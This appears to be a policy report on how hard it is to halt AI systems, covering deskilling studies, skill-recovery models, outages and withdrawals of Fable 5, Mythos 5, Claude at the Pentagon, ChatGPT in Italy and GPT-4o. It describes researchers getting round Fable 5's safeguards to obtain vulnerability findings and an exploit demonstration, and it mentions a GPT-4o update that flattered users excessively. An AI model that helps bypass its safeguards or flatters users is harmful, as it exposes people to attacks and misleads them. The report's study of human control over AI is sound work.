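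A Norwegian trial came closer to testing a halt because its researchers took the AI away altogether. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% after losing it. For inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but the difference between the first and last figures disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctors performed the procedures.

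Pedersen and colleagues therefore found neither deskilling nor lasting improvement. The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. For experienced Norwegian doctors, the confidence interval runs from 24% lower odds to 12% higher, so a loss at the mild end of the Polish range is still possible. These doctors also gained nothing measurable from the AI while they had it, and may have relied on it very little. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so there is little data to judge them by.

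Experiments on other kinds of work use random assignment, but most last less than an hour. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with 1,222 people. In one, participants practised fractions with or without a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these, against 74% for the others. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few practice problems, and weak participants could avoid exclusion by copying the chatbot, so more of them may have remained in the chatbot group.

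When Liu and colleagues fixed this flaw by testing participants beforehand, the gap shrank, with AI users solving 71% of problems and the others 77%. Most of the gap came from people who said they had mainly asked for answers, who solved 65%. People who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as those with no AI. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the less motivated may have asked for answers more often. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar pattern with logic puzzles, where people who had requested AI help later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for the rest.

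Professionals can be affected too. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned AI to some of 52 software developers who were learning an unfamiliar programming library. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), those with AI didn't finish significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a later test without it. This was more a failure to learn a new skill than the loss of an old one. Such failures may be the greater danger to an organisation that would need its staff to take over if the AI were halted, because it can keep its experienced staff for years while the recruits who will replace them never learn to work without AI.

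Other experiments, however, found that using AI improved people's later performance. Contractor and Reyes gave some of 211 people an AI assistant and found that access raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026). Most of the gain remained a week later, especially among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts. In a trial described in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), 187 dental students at Wuhan University trained for a week, and those with ChatGPT as well as instructional videos scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on an unaided virtual-reality test. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees first taught with AI did better in later colonoscopies, though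 they studied only six doctors.

Loss of skill is therefore a real risk, but not inevitable. It seems most likely where people let AI produce the answer and least likely where they use it to understand the work. An organisation that adopts AI to save labour will tend to encourage people to let it produce the answer.

### Would the skills come back after a halt?

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what a decade of delegation does. Two groups of researchers used mathematical models instead. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, track a person's skill, H, and the share of work that the person delegates to AI, D. Both run from 0 to 1. Skill changes at the rate

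dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The term before the minus sign represents learning. People learn only from the work they still do themselves, and they learn faster if they already have some skill to build on and some left to gain. The constant α sets the speed of learning, while ε, normally 0.01, lets a person with no skill start learning slowly. The term after the minus sign represents forgetting, which grows with the share of work delegated.

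People delegate more and more whenever the AI's capability exceeds their own skill, and delegation rises faster when others are delegating too. As people delegate, they lose practice and fall further behind the AI, which gives them more reason to delegate.

In simulations of 100 people, the loop produced a tipping point. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at K = 0.90 and 0.05 at K = 0.95. A modest improvement in the AI could therefore eliminate most of the human skill available as a fallback. People also kept less skill when the AI was more reliable, because each failure forces them to practise. At K = 0.90, people whose AI was unavailable a quarter of the time kept 2.7 times as much skill as people whose AI never failed.

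Park and colleagues call the tipping point a hypothesis, and their data support it only weakly. They set the forgetting rate for each occupation from a single measurement, so the model was bound to fit that measurement. For endoscopy they used the Polish decline, but the Norwegian results would have given a rate indistinguishable from zero. The model also fits school mathematics scores from 15 countries well, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation, but many other things changed in those schools. On the researchers' own measure, which divides AI scores on professional tests by expert scores, GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in March 2023. They acknowledge that test scores overstate how well AI does a whole job.

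Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, identify what creates the tipping point. They first hold the delegated share, p, fixed. Skill then settles at

(1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp)

where Δ is the strength of forgetting relative to learning. If Δ is 2, a person who always delegates a fifth of the work ends up with two-thirds of full skill, and one who delegates half ends up with a third. There is a loss, but no collapse.

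The collapse appears only when people adjust their delegation to performance, using AI more whenever it does better than they do. The two stable outcomes are then full skill with no delegation and no skill with complete delegation. Which one a person reaches depends on where they start. With Δ still at 2, when the person and the AI both have skill 0.5, the person becomes dependent if they begin by delegating more than a third of the work. When both have skill 0.9, delegating just over 5% is enough. Better AI makes the decline into dependence easier to start, and keeps it pleasant for longer because people perform better with AI than they could alone.

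Suppose an official then halts the AI. Park and colleagues describe the dependent state as practically irreversible, because learning requires skill and almost none is left. They estimate that relearning takes roughly 1/(αε), or 100/α at their usual ε of 0.01. But their own equation implies a much faster recovery. If a halt forces delegation to zero, a person with no skill reaches half of full skill after about 4.6/α, since learning speeds up as skill returns. In their simulations, cutting ε from 0.25 to 0.01 lengthened recovery only 2.8-fold, whereas their estimate would predict 25-fold.

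In Huang and Vishnoi's model, any skill above zero eventually grows back to full once the AI is gone. Recovery starts slowly here too. Climbing from 1% to 50% of full skill takes about three times as long as climbing from 25% to 50%. In both models, then, deskilling makes a halt longer and more expensive but not permanent. That may be enough to deter the holder of the override power, because the patients or customers who need the service cannot wait while staff relearn how to provide it.

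The bleak results also depend on the models leaving out mandatory practice and the hiring of outside experts. In the basic versions, people also can't learn by studying the AI's work. When Huang and Vishnoi allow such learning, dependent people keep some skill. The experiments with explanations and dental training suggest that this version is more realistic for at least some users.

### What happens when everyone uses the same system?

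A halt is easiest to bear when it affects only a few organisations, because the others can lend staff, take on customers or share capacity. They can't do this if they all rely on the halted system. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* cites an estimate that ChatGPT accounted for 77% of traffic to generative AI services. Web traffic is a poor measure of business use, but the figure suggests how concentrated the market can be.

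Organisations that choose different AI products may still depend on the same model or cloud provider. In Wu's registry, upstream cloud services account for 27% of the AI disruptions with a stated cause, more than any other category. A bank that uses two AI companies to have a backup might therefore lose both services when one data centre stops.

Convergence raises the danger as well as the halting cost. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK*, a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, that tampering with a shared model, data source or update can expose otherwise independent organisations to the same failure. Because the harm from such a failure grows along with the halting cost, the halting threshold may barely move, unlike in the earlier case of criminal misuse.

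Connections between systems also make AI harder to halt, though less visibly. Thapa and colleagues imagine an electricity operator that uses an AI assistant to sort incidents, plan maintenance and advise on switching. Other tools and automated workflows reuse the assistant's output. In their scenario, an attacker corrupts a source the assistant consults, and bad advice spreads through these connections to neighbouring systems.

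The same connections would spread the effects of a halt. Maintenance software that waits for the assistant's list of priorities would stall, and so might the crews who wait for the software. An official who estimated the effects by asking who uses the assistant would miss both the software and the crews. The operator can prevent these delays by giving each connected tool a way to continue without the assistant's input, but it has to do this before the emergency.

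### What do unplanned outages reveal?

Outages roughly show what a halt would be like, because AI services stop without anyone choosing a convenient time. They are also common. In the 15,600 hours that Wu compared with trading, from January 2025 to October 2026, at least one of 17 AI companies had a substantial disruption affecting developers about 14% of the time.

The earliest evidence comes from the stock market. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, found that trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages, especially for firms that had just released news. Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, reports that the study covered eight outages between February and August 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to about four hours, and puts the drop at roughly 10%. Lee puts it at roughly 6%. The drop became marked only about half an hour into an outage.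 Investors were therefore probably using ChatGPT to digest information before they traded, since volume would have dropped immediately if ChatGPT had been placing the trades itself.

The ChatGPT outages did limited harm to the market. Prices moved less and each trade affected them less, which Cheng and colleagues take as a sign that fewer well-informed investors were trading. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* also links outages to prices adjusting more slowly to new information. The market still worked, though somewhat less efficiently, and no one needed ChatGPT to buy or sell.

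Wu's blockchain data separate two kinds of dependence more cleanly, because the ledger records both when people release a trading program and when it trades. On the day of an eight-hour disruption to Anthropic's or OpenAI's services, the number of accounts that released a new trading program fell to 67% of normal (95% confidence interval 49% to 92%). It was 66% two days later and appeared to rebound the day after that. Over the four days, releases were about 15% below normal, so some of the missing releases were only delayed.

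Programs already in operation kept trading as usual. During outages across all the AI companies, one common type of trade continued at 99% of its normal rate. The likely reason is that these programs have to react within milliseconds and a request to a cloud-based AI model takes seconds, so developers use AI to write the programs but not to run them.

Staff can also keep some of the benefit of an AI system during an outage, because they have learned from using it. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it failed.

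These studies probably understate the cost of an emergency halt. Users expect an outage to end within hours, so a developer can do something else until the service returns, but a halt of unknown length would force the developer to find a replacement. The outages in the stock-market research also date from 2023, when far fewer people used AI and they used it for fewer tasks. However, outages may be worse than halts in one respect, since the holder of an override can sometimes warn users and stop a system in stages.

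### Where does AI advise, and where does it operate?

The disruption from a halt depends heavily on whether AI advises the people who do a job or does the job itself. People who lose an AI adviser keep working, though more slowly or less well, but work that AI does itself stops until somebody or something else takes over. Most of the best-measured cases involve advice.

| Function | What the AI does | Effect of losing it | Dependence |
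|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy | Marks possible growths for a doctor | No clear loss of skill in Norway; unaided detection 6 percentage points lower in Poland | Slight |
| Stock trading | Helps investors digest information | Volume about 6% to 10% lower | Slight in 2023 |
| Writing blockchain trading programs | Writes and tests code | About a third fewer accounts releasing programs that day, with some catching up | Moderate but brief |
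| Running those programs | Little or nothing while trades are under way | No measurable change | Very slight |
| Breast screening | Helps decide how many radiologists read a scan | Up to 80% more readings for the staff, if the service has cut its staff | Potentially heavy |

Breast screening shows how an AI can go from advising a service to running part of it without anyone announcing the change. Radiologists still read every mammogram, but the AI decides which ones get a second reading, and a service can plan its staffing around that decision. Once the last spare radiologist leaves, halting the AI becomes harder because the service no longer has the staff to read every mammogram twice, even though the AI's formal role hasn't changed.

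Financial regulators have noticed the growing reliance on AI for advice. Chong reports that the acting chair of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US audit regulator, described the outage research as part of "growing evidence" that investors and analysts use AI to interpret financial information. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, cited the same research as a way to measure how AI affects price swings. Reliance is also uneven within finance. *Generative AI and Asset Management* reports that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 2% to 4% more a year than those that didn't, while other kinds of fund gained nothing. A hedge fund would therefore oppose a long halt more strongly than most of its competitors.

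AI is taking a more direct role in operating energy, water, transport and health care services. Thapa and colleagues describe systems that summarise information, use tools, and support or automate decisions in settings that must run continuously and leave little time for testing. An operator can limit the disruption from a halt by restricting what the AI may do and requiring a person to approve each important action. But approval is a weak fallback if the person has come to accept whatever the AI recommends.

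If the AI were halted, military analysts who use it to summarise intelligence reports could go back to reading the reports themselves. But a commander whose air defences rely on AI to pick out incoming missiles could not switch it off during an attack without exposing whatever the defences protect. Peacetime outages would reveal little about how much harm such a halt would do, because that depends on what an enemy does during it.

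The disruption from halting an AI model is also hard to estimate in advance, because employees use some AI systems without approval or documentation, for instance to write code or troubleshoot equipment. Thapa and colleagues call these systems "shadow AI". Since no inventory lists these uses, a minister who asks infrastructure companies what would fail if a model stopped could get an honest answer that greatly understates the disruption. A minister who suspects this may be reluctant to halt the model at all.

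## What happened when AI systems in use were withdrawn?

Since 2023, governments and companies have withdrawn several AI systems that many people were using. In June 2026 a US government order took two of Anthropic's models offline within hours, but the same government needed seven months to remove Anthropic's Claude models from its armed forces. Italy suspended ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, brought it back within days, and retired it from ChatGPT six months later.

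### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards meant to block that ability. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

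Researchers at Amazon soon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the matter to senior officials on Thursday 11 June (Nolan, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). The White House asked the National Security Agency to check, and the agency concluded that users could remove the safeguards, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026).

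At about 1 p.m. on Friday the White House phoned Anthropic and gave it roughly 90 minutes to disable both models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow. The formal order, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., barred all foreign nationals from the two models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

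Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the order that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might gain access to the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He relied on a 2018 law that lets his department control exports of emerging technologies. An export control expert said the department had never used that power. Others doubted that it applied, because customers reach an AI model remotely and the export regulations don't cover remote access.

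Anthropic complied but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order gave no details of the danger. The company called the flaws minor and already known, and saw no reason to recall a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It accepted, however, that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

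The company later tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. An attacker who lost Fable 5 could have used one of those. If the Amazon technique was the whole danger, the halt had almost no chance of averting harm, and by the decision rule above, even a halt that caused little disruption would not have been worth ordering.

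The government's stronger argument was that a bypass might unlock more than had been shown, since Fable 5's safeguards were the main barrier between the public and Mythos 5's hacking abilities. But Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre examined both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Although this is the company's account, published after the dispute ended, it suggests that the original order was a response to weak evidence of danger.

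David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave a different reason for the order. He wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted reluctantly when Amodei refused. By his account, the halt was partly a way to make the company cooperate.

Security specialists feared that the order would deprive American defenders of tools that Chinese developers and state-backed hackers would keep. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter against the order that nearly 150 security leaders signed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, said that the prompts were designed to support defensive work.

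Politicians abroad objected that their countries were exposed to such withdrawals. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5, but hospitals could hardly have come to depend on it after three days.

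### Who kept access

The order covered only Anthropic's two newest models. The company's other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model most customers could still use. Some Glasswing partners also kept Mythos Preview, a version Anthropic had given them in April. Outlook Business reported that Cisco, which makes network equipment, and Dragos, a security firm, had confirmed to Bloomberg that they still had it. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had an invitation to join the programme but learned on the day of the order that it would not get access.

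heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* explains that the order named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so it probably never covered the preview. Some partners' continued access to the preview may therefore not have been an exemption for favoured companies, although it looks like one. Anthropic would not tell Bloomberg how it had decided which partners kept access.

The government chose who got Mythos 5 back first. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access for a list of approved organisations and for its own foreign employees. He could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed off for everyone, so the version with fewer safeguards came back before the safer one. That order makes sense if the danger lay in who used the model, but it also left Lutnick deciding which organisations would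 have the best tools.

### How much work did the halt disrupt?

The best measurement comes from *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026), which used the suspension to test whether software developers get more done with a better model. The study counts pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, and checks whether each was merged within seven days. It compares 297 developers who used Fable 5 during its three days on the market with 8,908 Opus 4.8 users who never used Fable 5.

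Fable 5 users switched almost at once. Of their pull requests that named a Claude model, 82.3% named Fable 5 before the order. During the suspension, 0.9% named Fable 5 and 74.6% named Opus 4.8. Their merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5 than when they didn't (95% confidence interval -1.4 to 4.3). They opened 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5's release and 5.2 after its return.

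Hua's result is better evidence about the effect of this halt than about the quality of AI models. Developers had merged their own work in 95% of the sampled pull requests, so a merge shows only that a developer was satisfied. They were also already merging more than 90% of pull requests, which left little room for a better model to raise the rate. But losing a valuable model could easily have lowered it, and Hua found no clear fall.

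The study could not have detected harm from a halt that affected both groups equally, as would have happened if the arrival of Fable 5's former users had slowed Opus 4.8 for everybody. It also covers only public software projects, and within them only developers whose pull requests name the model they used. Nobody has published a similar measurement for the security teams that Stamos and the others worried about.

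The halt caused little disruption for two reasons. First, Fable 5 had been available for only three days, which is why the consultancy Gartner, in *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*, expected little immediate damage. Second, the fallback, Opus 4.8, was already in place and nearly as good. It solved 69.2% of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro, a standard coding test, against 80.0% for Fable 5. An order covering every Claude model would have removed that fallback too, so this case doesn't show how disruptive such an order would be.

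Some customers may still have had trouble. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that software that automatically adopts the newest model could have moved a company onto Fable 5 without anyone deciding to use it. Gartner advised companies not to rely on automatic replacement, and to pause any work that could not tolerate a weaker model or, in some cases, hand it back to people.

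### The terms of the return

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after it was withdrawn. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these models and future ones. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

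Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, and Opus 4.8 answers those instead. Within days, some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. In the first two weeks after its return, only 26.9% of the pull requests in Hua's treated group named Fable 5. The new restrictions may be one reason the share was low, but Anthropic had also limited how much of a subscription customers could use on Fable 5, and many had presumably found Opus 4.8 good enough.

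The episode shows that officials will sometimes switch off a popular AI system. It still fits a more careful version of the argument, because officials need little evidence to order a halt that causes little disruption. But the administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which gave it another motive. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Sacks denied any connection with the earlier dispute. Nobody can say how much the limited disruption contributed to the decision unless the same officials act as quickly against a company they like.

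### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

That dispute was over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract from July 2025, and the data company Palantir had brought Claude onto classified networks. eWeek reported that the military used Claude during the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Claude also ran inside Maven, Palantir's system for sorting and analysing intelligence. Anthropic wanted guarantees that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for "all lawful purposes".

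On 27 February 2026, President Trump told most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately but gave the Pentagon six months because the technology was already embedded in military platforms, according to PBS. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk the same day. The next day, the United States attacked Iran while the US military's Middle East headquarters was still using Anthropic's tools for targeting and intelligence, according to Quartz.

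The difference between the two deadlines is the best evidence here that dependence slows a halt. On the same day and for the same reason, one president ordered civilian agencies to stop using the company's AI immediately but gave the armed forces six months. The six-month deadline alone could have meant that nobody thought the danger was urgent, but that would not explain why the civilian agencies got no time.

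In a memo on 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days to stop using Claude, including in systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, according to CBS News. Davies warned of "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter" if adversaries exploited vulnerabilities. But she also reserved the power to exempt activities critical to national security "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", which would let them keep Claude beyond the deadline, according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). If she meant the warning literally, she probably allowed six months because stopping sooner looked even worse. Alternatively, the warning may have been mostly a way to apply pressure in a contract dispute. Davies dropped the phrase "an unacceptable supply chain risk" from a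 nearly identical memo four weeks later, which lends that reading some support.

Replacing Claude was slow even where doing so had the highest priority. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to begin moving operations in Iran to something else, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimates that swapping one model for another on a classified network would take minutes, but that retraining the people who rely on it would take much longer.

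The deadline also slipped. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August, but Davies' first memo moved the deadline to 2 September and her second moved it to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). Contractors had to find every use of Claude in their systems before they could remove it, which was hard because software companies build on each other's products and a customer may not know which ones contain Claude. "Shadow AI" creates the same inventory problem, but here even approved software could hide the dependence.

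Some of the delay came from slow administration rather than dependence. The Air Force took seven weeks, until 21 May, to issue its own order, which was less than a page long and mostly passed on Davies' instruction.

Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers by 10 September. According to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, he said that Maven had moved months earlier. Maven, the most important system, was therefore not the last to change, and the remaining work was probably scattered through many smaller systems. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, also attributes the overrun to the number of systems that contained Claude.

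Michael said the transition had "been great" and that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better. He had a strong incentive to say so, and he offered no measurements. He admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of one's opinion of Anthropic, because that model could have fallen behind its rivals.

BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported in early October, a little over seven months after Hegseth's announcement, that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The courts have disagreed about the blacklisting. On 27 August, a federal judge in California struck down the wider campaign against the company but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026). A federal appeals court in Washington then upheld the blacklisting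 from military contracts on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A victory for Anthropic would probably not bring Claude back, because the military has moved on and neither court has questioned its right to choose a supplier.

That appeals court had refused in April to suspend the designation, reasoning that a suspension would force the military to keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" in the middle of a war. Three weeks earlier, Stanley had cited operations in the same war when he explained how long it would take to replace Claude. A war can make officials more anxious to get rid of an AI system they doubt, while also making it harder for them to do without it.

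### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, made the first well-known attempt to withdraw a popular chatbot. At the end of March 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on personal data and did not check users' ages, and it cited a recent leak of users' conversations and payment details. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, four months after launching it, and restored it on 28 April after adding privacy notices, an age check, and a way to object to the use of personal data.

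In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied how Italy's ChatGPT ban affected programmers. They compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy and other European countries. Italian developers' output fell by about half in the first two business days, then recovered. Italians' use of tools for getting round internet restrictions rose significantly over the same period, judging by Google searches and traffic on Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

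That drop should be treated with caution. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later paper by the same economists, covered more than 36,000 users and found more mixed results. Less experienced developers briefly wrote more and better code after the ban. Experienced developers became less productive at routine tasks, though Hua notes that their overall output did not change. These results are hard to reconcile with a halving of output across the profession. Most likely, the ban briefly interrupted work while people looked for a way around the block, then had small effects that differed between groups.

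Circumvention of any override lowers both the halting cost and the chance of averting harm. If a third of ordinary users and a third of dangerous ones evade the block, both fall by about a third and the halting threshold doesn't change. But dangerous users will usually try harder. If two-thirds of them get through while only a third of ordinary users do, the threshold doubles, even though the halting cost is lower. The people who evaded Italy's ban mainly exposed their own data, whereas someone who evaded a ban on a hacking tool would put other people at risk.

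### GPT-4o and attachment to a model

OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o shows that a better product isn't always an adequate fallback. The company launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it released GPT-5. Many users protested. Some had built working habits around the old model, and others missed its warmth and compared losing it to losing a friend. Within a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had underestimated how much people valued things about GPT-4o, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

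No government had ordered this withdrawal, and OpenAI was not responding to an emergency. But attachment like this would add to the harm caused by an emergency halt, and an official who asked only whether another model could do the same tasks would overlook it. In April 2025 OpenAI had reversed an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, which took only days because the previous version was ready to replace it. Removing the whole model, which some people liked partly for its agreeable manner, proved much harder.

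OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI said that by then only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day. That could still be several hundred thousand people, and some protested again, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. In the intervening six months, it had moved nearly everyone to newer models and adjusted those models' personality in response to complaints. GPT-4o was older and some of its remaining users were very attached to it, but far fewer people depended on it than before.

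### Comparing the withdrawals

| System withdrawn | Time in use | Fallback | How long it took, and how long it lasted | Who bore the cost | Did the decision hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | 3 days | Opus 4.8 and rival models | Offline within hours, for 19 days | Users worldwide, security teams, Anthropic | Until Anthropic accepted the government's terms |
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | At least 7 months | Rival models, not yet installed | Just over 7 months to remove; still in force | The military, its contractors, Anthropic | Yes, after the deadline slipped |
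| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | 4 months | Other tools, or evasion of the block | Offline almost at once, for 4 weeks | Italian users, OpenAI | Until OpenAI changed the service |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | 15 months | GPT-5 | Offline at once, for a few days | Attached users, then OpenAI | No |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | 21 months | Newer models, already in wide use | Two weeks' notice; permanent | A small group of attached users | Yes |

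The number of users predicts very little about how hard an AI system is to withdraw. By Anthropic's account, Fable 5 reached hundreds of millions of people and was withdrawn in an afternoon, whereas the Pentagon's withdrawal involved far fewer users and took more than seven months. Age is not a good predictor either, since OpenAI found GPT-4o easier to retire at 21 months than at 15. In the quick withdrawals, people had a substitute they could use the same day. The exception is GPT-4o in August 2025, when many users refused the substitute and OpenAI backed down.

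It also seems to matter whether a halt harms the holder of the power to order it. An abrupt halt in the middle of a war would have hurt the Pentagon, and it gave itself time. OpenAI faced angry customers who could cancel their subscriptions, and it backed down within a day. Lutnick and the Garante cut off other people's service and acted fastest, and neither relented until the company had made changes. Many of the people Lutnick cut off were foreigners who could not vote against his government. Five decisions are far too few to establish a rule, but the pattern matches the earlier prediction that a company will be slower than a government to halt its own system.

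None of these decisions stopped an AI system that was running essential infrastructure. The Pentagon's came closest, but the military kept using Claude in its wartime operations until it could install another supplier's system, so it never had to work without AI. The reasons for the withdrawals were possible misuse, privacy, a contract dispute and a product launch, rather than a system being out of control, and all of them left time to negotiate or change course. If a system were actively causing harm, the holder of an override power would have more reason to act but less time to prepare a fallback, and these cases don't show which would matter more.

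The known withdrawals are also a biased sample. A withdrawal makes the news, but an official who considers one and decides against it seldom leaves a public record. The known cases therefore probably include too many halts whose disruption officials could accept, and too few of the more disruptive ones that the argument about dependence concerns.

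## Have authorities halted other systems that society depended on?

The AI withdrawals of recent years never deprived the public of an essential service, but governments have halted other systems that people depended on. The United States grounded its civilian aircraft in September 2001, and Japan took its nuclear reactors offline after the Fukushima accident of 2011. These cases show that governments sometimes use an override even when it is very disruptive. But in March 2023 Swiss authorities did not use a finished plan for the failing bank Credit Suisse, and the United States has given up its power to make civilian GPS less accurate.

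### American airspace in 2001

The United States had Cold War plans to ground air traffic by sending all non-military aircraft to diversion airports once officials confirmed a defence emergency. *Shutdown national airspace system was organized mayhem* (AIN, 2007), an aviation trade article, reports no public sign that anyone field-tested the plans after autumn 1962.

On 11 September 2001, hijackers flew two airliners into the World Trade Center. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, first ordered a partial halt. Its administrator, Jane Garvey, stopped all departures at 9:26 a.m., AIN reports. A third airliner hit the Pentagon at 9:37. Ben Sliney was on his first day as operations manager of the FAA's command centre. The centre learned of the Pentagon crash from television, and Sliney then told controllers to land every aircraft at the nearest airport,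 according to the *Rutgers Law Review*'s *Special Section*.

More than 4,500 aircraft were in the air. Controllers had cleared the sky of commercial and private flights by 12:16 p.m. on September 11, 2001, according to the National Archives' *Shutting Down the Sky* (2021), though AIN reports that the last civilian flight landed at 2:07 p.m. The FAA soon let medical, military and police flights take off again if they supplied the name and social security number of everyone on board. Airports stayed closed for a few days, and Reagan National, which is close to the Pentagon, stayed closed for almost a month, according to the encyclopedia article *Air traffic control during the September 11 attacks*.

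The cost of the closure is hard to separate from the cost of the attacks. Within two weeks, Congress approved $5 billion in compensation for airlines, but this also covered losses after flights resumed, when frightened passengers stayed away.

The landing order probably prevented no further crash. No fifth plane is known to have been hijacked, and the hijackers of the fourth, United 93, would not have obeyed a controller. That plane crashed in Pennsylvania after its passengers fought back. But Sliney could not know how many hijackers remained, and an order to land would reveal any aircraft that refused. Halting was therefore also the quickest way to gather evidence, although the earlier calculation about waiting treated the two as alternatives.

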